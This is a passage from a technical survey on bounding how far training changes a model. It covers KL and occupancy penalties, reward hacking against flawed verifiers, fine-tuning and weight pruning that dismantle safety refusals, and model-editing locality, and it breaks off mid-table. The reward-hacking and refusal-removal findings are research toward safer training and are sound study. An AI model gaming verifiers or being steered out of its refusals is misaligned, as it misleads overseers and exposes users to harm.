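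In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) found this pattern in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. A policy whose doses were close to the reference policy's drove glucose far outside the healthy range. They propose limiting the change in the occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits over time, with later visits given less weight.

They prove a bound on the true reward. It assumes that the proxy reward has a correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference visits. If both gains are in standard deviations under the reference, then

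true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √((1−r²) χ²) ),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, for example, any proxy gain above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees that the true reward has risen. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give such a guarantee in general. But their own guarantee concerns the average true reward, so it does not bound a specified harm, and a designer who cannot measure the true reward has to guess r.

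They compared penalties in five environments, each with a flawed reward:

- In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed. Without a penalty, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway moved freely, and the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.
- In a pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns.
- In the glucose simulator, the proxy put the cost of insulin first.
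- In RLHF, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.
- In a small grid world, a robot that waters tomatoes got extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appeared to be watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy |
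|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse in every environment. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, however, policies trained with the KL penalty on actions performed about as well as the reference, whereas the occupancy penalty allowed real improvement. These results are for the penalty weight that worked best in each case, which a designer could identify only by measuring the true reward. The occupancy penalty is also approximate, because a second network has to estimate the occupancy divergence during training.

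For a chat model that gives single answers, the two kinds of limit are equivalent because the whole answer counts as one action. The RLHF row therefore compares only χ² with KL, and the difference is small. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction to matter for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations. In the insulin example, the KL summed over all decisions is 5 nats, so a limit on that sum would also detect the change, but a limit on the average per decision would not.

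### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Automated checks make errors too. A program can pass every available test and still be wrong, and training then rewards it like a correct one. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse what a KL penalty can do about this. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, which they call hacks. If training starts at the reference model and follows the exact gradient, then

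KL(new model‖reference) ≤ (1 − initial acceptance rate)/β,

and by Pinsker's inequality the probability of a hack changes by at most the square root of half that KL.

With an initial acceptance rate of 60% and β = 0.1, the KL divergence could reach 4 nats. The bound on the change in the rate of hacks then exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out. Guaranteeing that the rate changes by at most ten percentage points would require β = 20, and a penalty that large would also leave the model little room to learn.

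Even a strong penalty limits only the size of the change, and Moya and colleagues show that it cannot guarantee that the model changes for the better. Two worlds could have the same verifier but swap which of the accepted answers are correct and which are hacks. The rewards, the penalty and every update would be identical in both worlds, so any training method that makes hacks rarer in one makes correct answers rarer in the other. Therefore, no method that uses only the verifier's feedback can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. A penalty may even do harm if the reference model gives the correct answer half the time and training has raised this to 80%, because pulling the model back towards the reference undoes part of the gain.

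In Moya and colleagues' language-model experiment, a small Qwen model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had designed the task to be easy to hack. Each prompt contained a wrong answer that the verifier would accept, and earlier training had taught the model both correct answers and hacks. When they used the true correctness of a quarter of the accepted answers to correct the updates, 95.2% of answers were correct. The company would likewise need some independent judgement of which replies are harmful.

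Li, Pandey and Chen report an exact result that shows how a reference model's faults carry over to the trained model. If the verifier gives every accepted answer the same reward, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference model's probability of each accepted answer to a prompt by the same factor. Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer 35% of the time and a hack that the verifier accepts 5% of the time, and its other answers are rejected. With a very weak penalty, the trained model gives 87.5% correct answers and 12.5% hacks. Hacks are still one in eight accepted answers, but their share of all answers is two and a half times what it was before training.

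Real training can depart from this in either direction. Li, Pandey and Chen trained a tiny network to multiply single digits while the verifier also accepted one wrong answer per problem. When each wrong answer was accepted for only one of the 64 problems, training without a penalty greatly reduced hacking, because the model was penalized for giving the same answer to the other problems. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.3 removed this benefit, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. When one wrong answer was accepted for every problem, a higher learning rate greatly increased hacking, and a pull towards the reference would have helped. The penalty's value therefore depends on whether the reference model makes fewer of these errors than a model trained without the penalty would.

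### Ordinary and pessimistic reward models

Limits on update size often do keep a model safe when the reward is an ordinary learned one. In the RLHF experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues, performance improved slightly with the KL penalty and collapsed without it. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a 1-billion-parameter model that summarizes online posts. A larger language model compared its summaries with human ones. Before reinforcement learning, the model won 25.6% of the comparisons. After training, it won 40.2% with a KL penalty and 7.2% without one.

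The penalty does not always reduce reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a test in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to score well with a judge model that gives verdicts without reasoning first. According to a stronger judge, penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 all led to much the same reward hacking as no penalty. These weights may have been too small, since even a weight of 0.1 lets a rare answer become thousands of times as likely if scores range from 0 to 1.

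Xu and colleagues also tried to fix the reward instead of constraining the model. Their method fine-tunes the reward model against an opponent that picks its answers by best-of-64 sampling. The reward model learns to lower the scores of those answers relative to a reference model's answers, while still predicting the human preferences in its data. This makes it pessimistic about answers whose high scores the data don't support. The next table shows the results of training the summarizer on each reward model.

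| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL from reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

With the pessimistic reward, the penalty was unnecessary and even seemed to hurt. The model moved 114 nats from its reference without the collapse that the ordinary reward caused, so a large distance does not prove reward hacking, at least on this task.

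This is good evidence that a better reward can replace a KL penalty, but it comes from small models and measures of quality, not harm. Xu and colleagues prove that their method performs nearly as well as any best-of-n policy that the preference data cover, if the reward model can represent the true reward. A reward model trained on preferences about summaries would learn nothing about harmful requests. A distance of 114 nats from the reference is too large to give a useful bound on any behaviour, so a company that trained this way would have to rely entirely on its reward model to preserve refusals.

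## Small weight changes and large behaviour changes

Trust regions and KL penalties limit how far a model's outputs move. A low learning rate, gradient clipping and LoRA instead restrict changes to its weights, which takes less work because nobody has to choose prompts or compare two models' answers. For these limits, the coverage premise is that a model whose weights have barely moved will treat harmful requests much as it did before. This depends far more on which direction the weights move than on how far.

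### The local rule

Let Δθ be the change in the weights, and take a single prompt. For a small change, the log-probability of an output y changes by approximately

ln p_new(y) − ln p_old(y) ≈ Δθᵀs(y) + ½ ΔθᵀH(y)Δθ,

where s(y) is the gradient of the log-probability and H(y) is its matrix of second derivatives. KL(old‖new) is minus the average of this quantity over the old model's outputs. The first term averages to zero, because probabilities must add up to 1 and some outputs can gain only what others lose. For the same reason, the average of H(y) is −F, where the Fisher information F is the average of s(y)s(y)ᵀ. What remains is the same approximation that gave the total KL of many small updates:

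KL ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ.

For a small step, the KL divergence between the model's old and new outputs is approximately half the squared length of the step times the curvature F in the step's direction. A step of length 0.01 in a direction of curvature 10,000 gives ½ × 10,000 × 0.01² = 0.5 nats. A step of the same length in a direction of curvature 0.01 gives 0.0000005 nats, a million times less.

The rule is reliable only for small changes, and it can badly underestimate how much more common a rare harm becomes. Suppose one weight controls whether a model complies with some request, and raising that weight by 0.001 raises the log-odds of compliance by 1. If the model complies 1% of the time, the curvature is 1,000² × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 10,000. A step of 0.01 then raises compliance to 99.6%, and the true divergence is 5.3 nats, while the rule predicts 0.5. If the model complies one time in a million,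 the curvature is only 1 and the rule predicts 0.00005 nats, yet the same step raises compliance to 2.2%. Curvature can be low because refusal is currently almost certain, even when that refusal is easy to undo.

### The prompts that count

F is an average over prompts, so a weight can matter a great deal for harmful requests and hardly at all for recipes. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, turn this into a lemma. They define a model's utility for a safety skill, such as refusing, as the average log-probability it gives to ideal replies on that skill's own prompts. If the original model already produces exactly the ideal distribution of replies, then

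loss of utility = average KL(old‖new) over the safety prompts.

The proof is that the ideal distribution and the old model are the same, so the loss is the average log-ratio between the old and new models over the old model's own replies, which is the definition of KL.

A limit measured only on the fine-tuning data does not bound how much the model changes on other prompts. Suppose a customer's data consists of recipes, and training holds the KL divergence on them below 0.001 nats. If the model now refuses some harmful request 50% of the time instead of 99%, the divergence on that request is 0.64 nats, but measurements on the recipes would not detect it. Adding safety prompts helps only if they have enough weight in the average. If they make up 1% of the mixture and refusals fall this much on all of them, they add only 0.0064 nats to the average, which is still within the limit of 0.01 that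 TRPO used.

Springer and colleagues acknowledge that no real model is ideal before fine-tuning, and show that their later theorems need only a weaker condition. Without the assumption of an ideal starting model, the loss is no longer exactly a KL divergence, but it still depends entirely on how the fine-tuned model replies to safety prompts.

### Why a random update should do little harm

There is a good argument that fine-tuning on an unrelated task ought to be safe, and Springer and colleagues state it as a theorem before arguing against it. They treat the update as a step of length η in a random direction among n weights. The expected loss of utility is then approximately

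η²/(2n) × trace(F),

or half the squared length times the average curvature.

If a model has 8 billion weights, with a curvature of 10,000 in 100 directions and 0.01 in all the others, its average curvature is about 0.0101. A random step of length 0.01 then produces a change of about 0.0000005 nats, almost the same as it would without the 100 sensitive directions. A random step would have to be about a thousand times longer to produce a change of 0.5 nats.

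The argument holds only if the update is random and the curvature stays fixed during training. Gradient updates are not random, because they follow the direction in which the fine-tuning loss falls fastest. Measurements of real models also suggest that refusals depend on a small part of the network and that ordinary training quickly changes that part.

### Deleting and freezing weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched for the weights responsible for refusals in Meta's Llama-2 chat models. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much the loss would change if that weight were zero. They computed the scores once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions, then deleted weights that ranked high for refusals but not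 for ordinary instructions.

Deleting fewer than 3% of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter model raised the attack success rate to nearly 100%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 before. Deleting 10% of the weights at random lowered accuracy to below 0.5. Accuracy fell to about 0.35 when the deletion targeted the highest-scoring weights for refusals without sparing those that ordinary tasks needed, so the weights used for refusals and for ordinary tasks overlap considerably.

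Pruning 3% of 7 billion weights is not a small step, since it sets about 200 million of them to zero. The experiment shows that the location of a change matters, but it provides little evidence of how small a harmful step can be.

Wei and colleagues tested weight limits more directly by freezing the safety-critical weights and fine-tuning the rest on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

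| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 19% | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing the chosen weights is the strictest possible limit on them, but it still failed once training used 50 examples. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. If so, a limit would have to cover more than the weights that support refusals today.

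It may be impossible to restrain the sensitive directions without also restraining learning. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, studied five Llama and Qwen models. They identified the main directions in which alignment or safety training had moved the weights, then kept only the part of a later update that lay along them. This part had more effect than an equally large part along random directions, whether the update came from training on mathematics or on harmful answers. Removing these directions from an update trained on 20% harmful data reduced both harmfulness and mathematical accuracy. They conclude that the model's behaviour in general is sensitive to these directions, which are not specific to safety.

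### How few updates it takes

Springer and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by He, Xia and Henderson that refusals in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped sharply within five gradient steps of training on ordinary instruction data.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same fragility in newer models. They trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 25 updates, making five passes over 100 Alpaca examples in batches of 20. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. When they chose examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data, the rate rose less, to 52.7%. After such a collapse, training on ten safety examples was enough to restore refusals and bring the rate down to 0%.

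Restricting the update with LoRA delayed the collapse. The rate was 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose less, from 4.5% to 9.1%. Smaller steps also help somewhat. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that, after fine-tuning on selected harmless examples, harmfulness rose to a plateau as the learning rate increased above 0.00005. It suggests a lower learning rate as a simple precaution.

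Guo and colleagues also estimated the Fisher information for refusals and for science questions. Averaged across the parts of the baseline network, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science. Extra safety training on about 10,000 refusals lowered the largest curvatures for refusals roughly a hundredfold in most layers. Training this flatter model on 100 ordinary examples still raised the attack success rate from 0% to 59.6%, so the lower curvature did not make its safety robust to further training.

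During that short training, the curvature for refusals in one part of the last layer grew 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science. Guo and colleagues think this growth is what makes refusals fragile. But the one-weight example above suggests that the growth may partly be a result of the lost refusals, because curvature is low when a refusal is nearly certain and rises as it becomes less certain. Either way, a limit weighted by the curvature at the start of training would have allowed much larger steps than it should have.

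### How a harmless path can bend

Springer and colleagues offer a theory of why training reaches sensitive directions even when its first steps avoid them. They assume three conditions, which they together call the Alignment Instability Condition.

1. Sensitivity is concentrated. A small number of directions have a curvature of at least λ, and the curvatures of all the others add up to almost nothing.
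2. The first step is harmless. The initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss has almost no component along the sensitive directions.
3. The path bends towards them. As training moves the weights, the gradient turns, and the turn has a component along the sensitive directions whose size, weighted by curvature, is at least γ. They call this curvature coupling.

To see the bending, approximate gradient descent as a continuous motion. If g is the initial gradient and B is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, then after a short training time t

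Δθ ≈ −t g + (t²/2) B g.

The second condition removes the first term from the sensitive directions, but the second term may point straight at them.

Two weights are enough for an example. Let the customer's task depend on a, let refusals depend on b, and start both at zero with a fine-tuning loss of −a − ab. At first only a change in a lowers the loss, so training leaves b alone. But as a grows, raising b begins to lower the loss as well, because of the product ab. After time t, a is about t and b is about t²/2. If b has a curvature of 10,000, the damage is

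½ × 10,000 × (t²/2)² = 1,250 t⁴,

or 0.125 nats at t = 0.1 and 2 nats at t = 0.2.

In the paper's fourth-power law, movement into the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time, and damage grows with the square of that movement, so damage grows with the fourth power of time. If the gradient pointed partly along the sensitive directions from the start, damage would grow only with the square of time. Fourth-power damage starts more slowly and then catches up. Halfway through a run, it is only a sixteenth of its final level, so a safety test at that point could be falsely reassuring.

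Elastic weight consolidation and null-space editing rely on a fixed map of sensitive directions, and the theory also explains how such a map can become outdated during training.

### Testing the theory

Springer and colleagues describe the degradation as "structurally inevitable". Their theorems support this only where all three conditions hold, and only for a short time near the starting point. The result depends mostly on the third condition, which they never measured because calculating the coupling for a language model would have taken too much computation. Readers therefore can't tell from the paper whether ordinary fine-tuning meets that condition.

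The printed proof also has a gap, because its error term can grow as t³, which for small t is larger than the t⁴ term it should leave intact. The two-weight example avoids this problem because its damage is exactly quadratic in b. For a real model, the fourth-power law needs a further argument that the error term is small.

The experiments tested the first condition and a score based on the local rule. To check for concentrated sensitivity, the team computed gradients on 100 safe replies and found that a few directions accounted for most of the curvature. Some of this concentration comes from the method, because an estimate from 100 replies can have curvature in at most 100 directions. The comparison by Guo and colleagues is better evidence because they used 100 examples each for refusals and science and found refusals more concentrated.

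Springer and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, both with LoRA and by updating all weights. Another language model rated the replies to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The "top" Alpaca examples are harmless ones that earlier researchers selected because their gradients resemble those of harmful data.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
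|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics, 100 random | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, "top" 100 | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Bad advice on medicine | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Risky advice on money | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

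Llama fine-tuned with LoRA is an exception to the paper's claim that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. Its harmfulness score was 1.10 after training on either dialogue summaries or school mathematics, slightly below the original 1.11. Qwen became much more harmful after training on the same mathematics examples. Any theory that fine-tuning inevitably causes damage has to explain this difference. Presumably coupling is weaker in Llama than in Qwen, but without a measurement of coupling, this is a guess.

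To predict the damage, the team computed an overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ, which is the local rule without the factor of one half, with F estimated on the safe replies. When they trained all the weights, the score separated the harmful and bad-advice datasets from the harmless ones but did not clearly identify the "top" Alpaca examples as harmful. They report low overlap for the harmless datasets as a group, although school mathematics raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42. With LoRA, the score was not clearly related to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original F does not describe, or that its damage comes from the bending that the score leaves out.

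Once F is available, the company could compute the score without harmful requests or a judge, which is a practical advantage. However, the calculation requires the fine-tuned weights, so the company could use the score to screen a model before release but not to choose a safe dataset before training.

### Safety basins

Other experiments make refusals look robust. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random changes to the weights of four open chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna), scaling each change to the size of the layer it affected. They tested the altered models on 80 harmful requests. Refusals stayed at their original level until the changes reached a threshold size, and collapsed almost immediately beyond it. Peng and colleagues call the region inside the threshold a safety basin. Its width varied between models, and larger models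 had wider basins.

Llama-2 and Vicuna withstood large random changes to their weights, but fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the attack success rate on 520 requests from 0.2% to 85.2% for Llama-2 and from 2.5% to 89.2% for Vicuna.

Both results follow from the geometry. A random change spreads its length over billions of directions, so almost none of it falls in the sensitive ones, whereas training can concentrate its movement there. *AsFT* (2025) defines a safety basin only for randomly chosen directions.

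In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared weight changes of equal size in several directions. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave refusals intact when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight. In the worst direction they found, every tested ability was gone at the smallest distance they plotted. Directions taken from real fine-tuning fell in between. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to an official later version behaved much like a random one. In the direction produced by training on Alpaca, abilities survived over a shorter distance. Moving in the direction produced by ten training steps on harmful data quickly removed refusals but left other abilities intact.

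The flat floor of a basin can also hide large changes in a model's probabilities. Peng and colleagues used deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. If the first token decides whether the model refuses, the probability of complying could rise from one in a million to 49% without changing the measured result. Chen and colleagues confirm that measures based on probabilities change smoothly instead of forming a basin. They argue that the basin is more than a threshold effect, because the wording of answers often changes inside it while the answers remain correct. That is a fair point about typical answers, but a company worried about rare harmful replies needs to know the probabilities.

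Peng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is safe as long as it keeps the model inside the basin. This is almost true by definition, since a basin is a region where the model still refuses, and the company can't use it to work out how far a particular training run may go. The room for error also shrinks during training. Bach and colleagues measured the average safety margin under random weight changes, on a scale where 100 is safest. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it fell from 78.5 to 57.0 after fine-tuning on random harmless examples, and to 48.8 after fine-tuning on the harmless examples with the largest gradients.

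A limit on distance can cover every direction, including the worst, if the company is willing to add random noise to the weights before each answer. Chen and colleagues apply a known theorem to such a model. If its average safety score is S before fine-tuning, the noise has standard deviation σ and the weights then move a distance r, the new score is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This holds however the customer chose the data. For Qwen2.5-7B, they found a score of at least 0.9 with σ = 0.003. The guaranteed score is then 0.61 at a distance of 0.003 and 0.02 at a distance of 0.01. The noise itself moves the roughly 7 billion weights by a total distance of about 250, which the model survives because the movement is random. But a single AdamW update at a common learning rate can cover a distance of nearly 2, so the guarantee would run out long before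 the first update was complete.

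## Locality constraints in model editing

If the direction of a weight change matters more than its length, an engineer could choose a direction that doesn't affect any behavior worth keeping. Model editing attempts this, since its locality requirement is that replacing one fact should leave unrelated answers unchanged. One editing method is proven to leave outputs for a chosen set of inputs exactly the same, which no limit on the length of a weight change can guarantee.

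### How an edit works

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block that ends in a weight matrix W. Editing methods treat this matrix as a memory. When the model reads the name "Lyon", for example, the block produces a vector k, called the key, and the matrix turns it into another vector, the value v = Wk. Later layers use the value to answer questions about Lyon.

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, describe an edit as two steps. A search by gradient descent first finds a value that would make the model give the new answer, leaving the weights alone. A formula then changes W so that the key produces that value. In MEMIT, a widely used method from 2022, the change Δ minimizes

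‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖².

K₁ and V₁ contain the keys and target values of the new facts, and K₀ and V₀ contain those of the facts to preserve. Nobody can list everything a model knows, so K₀ is a sample, typically 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. The solution is

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁) K₁ᵀ (λK₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

A larger λ protects the old facts better but fits the new ones less closely. The second term is a sum over all the preserved facts, so it can stay small even if one of them changes a lot, as long as the others barely change.

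### How researchers score locality

CounterFact, a common benchmark, consists of false facts to write into a model. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of changing Lyon's twin city from Beirut to Manila. The edit succeeds if the model then assigns Manila a higher probability than Beirut. The locality score, also called specificity, tests whether Beirut is still more likely than Manila on prompts about other cities, such as Los Angeles and Athens.

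This test compares only two answers, so a model that now names Paris as the twin city of Athens still passes if it ranks Beirut above Manila. A ruined model can also have a locality score near 50%. A model that ignored the city would prefer Manila equally often on both kinds of prompt, so its success and locality scores would add up to 100%. Llama-3-8B reached this state after 20,877 MEMIT edits, scoring 50.95% for success and 49.05% for locality.

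ZsRE, another benchmark, counts correct answers to the unrelated questions instead.

### A projection that protects old facts

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replace the preservation penalty with a hard constraint. They multiply each update by a projection matrix P, chosen so that PK₀ = 0. After the edit, the outputs for the preserved keys are

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = V₀.

The update maps every preserved key to zero, so the outputs for those keys stay exactly the same. This holds for any number of edits of any size, because each edit adds zero to those outputs. For the preserved keys, an exact projection would therefore satisfy the accumulation premise without any limit on distance.

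To construct P, Fang and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are directions in the space of keys. Each eigenvalue measures how large the preserved keys' components are along the corresponding direction. P keeps only the directions with an eigenvalue of zero, along which no preserved key has a component. An additional penalty discourages edits that disturb earlier ones.

They tested the method with 2,000 CounterFact edits, made in batches of 100. The table gives scores in percent.

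| Model and method | New facts | Paraphrased questions | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

AlphaEdit beat MEMIT on every score, and Llama kept its original performance on six tests of language ability after 3,000 edits. But the locality score still fell by more than 21 points, which is hard to reconcile with a proof that old facts cannot change.

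AlphaEdit's projection doesn't seem to help with single edits either. Liu, Zhu and colleagues made 1,000 separate edits to Llama-3-8B, each starting from the original model. Locality was 86.7% with AlphaEdit and 88.7% with MEMIT. Both are close to the unedited model's score of about 90%, so a company that changes one fact has little to worry about on this measure, though problems arise when it makes many edits.

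### Why the guarantee leaks

A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 entries, and K₀ contains 100,000 keys. With so many keys, at least some almost certainly have a component along any given direction. In *BetaEdit*, Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out that K₀K₀ᵀ typically has full rank, meaning that none of its eigenvalues is zero. Any nonzero update then changes at least one of the outputs that the edit was supposed to preserve.

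Fang and colleagues note in a footnote that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so they treat any direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as empty. If K₀K₀ᵀ is averaged over the keys, the eigenvalue is the mean squared component of the preserved keys along that direction. A direction along which the keys typically have a component of 0.05 has an eigenvalue of about 0.0025, so the method treats it as empty.

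Suppose a new fact's key has a component of 1 along this direction, and an edit uses that component to move the output by one unit. The same edit moves the output for a typical preserved key by 0.05 units. After 100 such edits, the preserved output has moved by 5 units if every edit moves it the same way, but by only 0.5 units if the edits move it at right angles to one another.

A stricter threshold would not clearly help. The new fact's key also comes from ordinary text, so its component along a nearly empty direction is probably small. If that component is 0.05 and the edit can use only this direction, the edit must multiply it by 20 to move the output by one unit. The output for a preserved key with the same component then also moves by one unit. Real edits spread over many directions, which reduces the unwanted change to preserved outputs but doesn't eliminate it.

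Full rank also explains the 21-point drop in the locality score. If the preserved keys together span every direction, any other key is a combination of them, so an update that changed none of their outputs could not change any fact. Any successful edit must therefore leak into some preserved facts, and the drop is a sign of that leakage.

Liu, Liu and Li measured the leakage directly, as the total change in the outputs for the preserved keys. Over 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, leakage grew steadily with AlphaEdit, whether or not the method protected earlier edits, and was often larger than with MEMIT. A soft penalty on every direction, as in MEMIT, can evidently preserve more than a hard constraint that ignores some directions, as in AlphaEdit.

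BetaEdit repairs AlphaEdit by restoring the preservation penalty alongside the projection and recomputing the projection every 1,000 edits to cover the facts already edited. The tests applied edits one at a time, which is harder than editing in batches. After 5,000 CounterFact edits, Llama with AlphaEdit no longer produced any of the new facts. MEMIT succeeded on 87.1% after 5,000 edits but on none after 10,000, while BetaEdit succeeded on 89.0% and 73.2%. Removing either change from BetaEdit reduced Llama's success to zero by 5,000 edits, but not GPT-J's.

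BetaEdit keeps the model working but doesn't keep the edits local. Liu, Liu and Li used a stricter locality test, which requires the correct answer to be the model's most likely one. After 10,000 edits, this score fell from 21.8% to 10.2% for Llama and from 14.0% to 3.8% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On ZsRE, Llama's locality score rose from 37.2% to 43.9%. This rise also means the edits changed unrelated answers, since the score would otherwise have stayed at 37.2%.

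The repair also depends on how the edit identifies a fact. BetaEdit and similar methods take the key from the subject's name, which differs from fact to fact in the benchmarks. When the researchers took the key from the last word of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is", the edits interfered with one another, and Llama failed completely by 2,000 edits even with protection for earlier edits. The researchers expect similar difficulty with several edits to one subject, or with long prompts that involve several subjects.

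Checking each update separately is not enough when a later operation, such as merging, can make the updates violate the constraint. Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*, considered institutions such as hospitals that each edit their own copy of a model and then merge the updates. They divided 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL among ten parties. Each party's update satisfied the projection constraint almost perfectly, but an existing merging rule multiplies each update by a different weight matrix, which can move it out of the protected directions. About 14% of the merged update, measured by length, fell outside them. Compared with making all the edits in one place, edit success dropped from 97.1% to 79.7% and locality from 64.4% to 60.2%. A simple average would have respected the constraint, as does the merging rule they propose.

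### Weights and values that enlarge each other

Leakage is only one reason that long sequences of edits fail. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found a feedback loop between the edited matrix and the values written into it. For the simplest kind of edit, they proved that

‖W after‖² = ‖W before‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²,

where v_old is the value that the key produced before the edit and v_new is its replacement. The matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one.

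The search for a new value starts from the old value and adds a correction. A larger matrix produces longer old values, so the search ends at longer new ones, and writing these into the matrix enlarges it further. In the reported measurements, the squared lengths of the old and new values rose roughly in proportion to the squared size of the matrix, and those of the new values rose faster. Each edit therefore multiplies the squared size by a roughly constant factor above 1, so the matrix grows exponentially. If the factor were 1.001, 5,000 edits would make the matrix about 12 times larger. The observed growth under MEMIT was close to exponential in both Llama-3-8B and GPT-J.

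Gupta and colleagues found that after 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, the edited matrices were more than ten times their original size with MEMIT and twice their original size with AlphaEdit. A model's final output depends on the sum of its layers' contributions, so an enlarged layer outweighs the others. With MEMIT, the five edited layers came to supply 85% of the total length of these contributions, and one layer's share rose from 1% to almost 40%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this helps the edits succeed at first, because the edited layers can override the others, but later destroys abilities that depend on the rest of the network.

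Limiting each update does not stop the feedback loop, because the next search still starts from a value that earlier edits have enlarged. PRUNE and RECT, two methods designed to restrain individual updates, failed on Llama as early as MEMIT did. A fixed cap on the length of every update would rule out exponential growth, but the total could still grow linearly without limit.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues instead control the value that each edit writes, using a method they call norm-anchor scaling. They first make 1,000 trial edits on the original model and record the typical length of the new values, about 5.3 for Llama-3-8B. During the actual editing, they keep the direction of each new value but rescale it to this length. As the matrix grows, old values eventually become longer than the fixed length, and from then on each edit shrinks the matrix. If the measured relation between the matrix and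 its values continues to hold, the size of the matrix stays bounded however many edits follow.

The table shows how many single CounterFact edits each method could make before a combined score for success, paraphrases and locality fell to 60 or below. The sequence had 20,877 edits.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, rescaled | GPT-J | GPT-J, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
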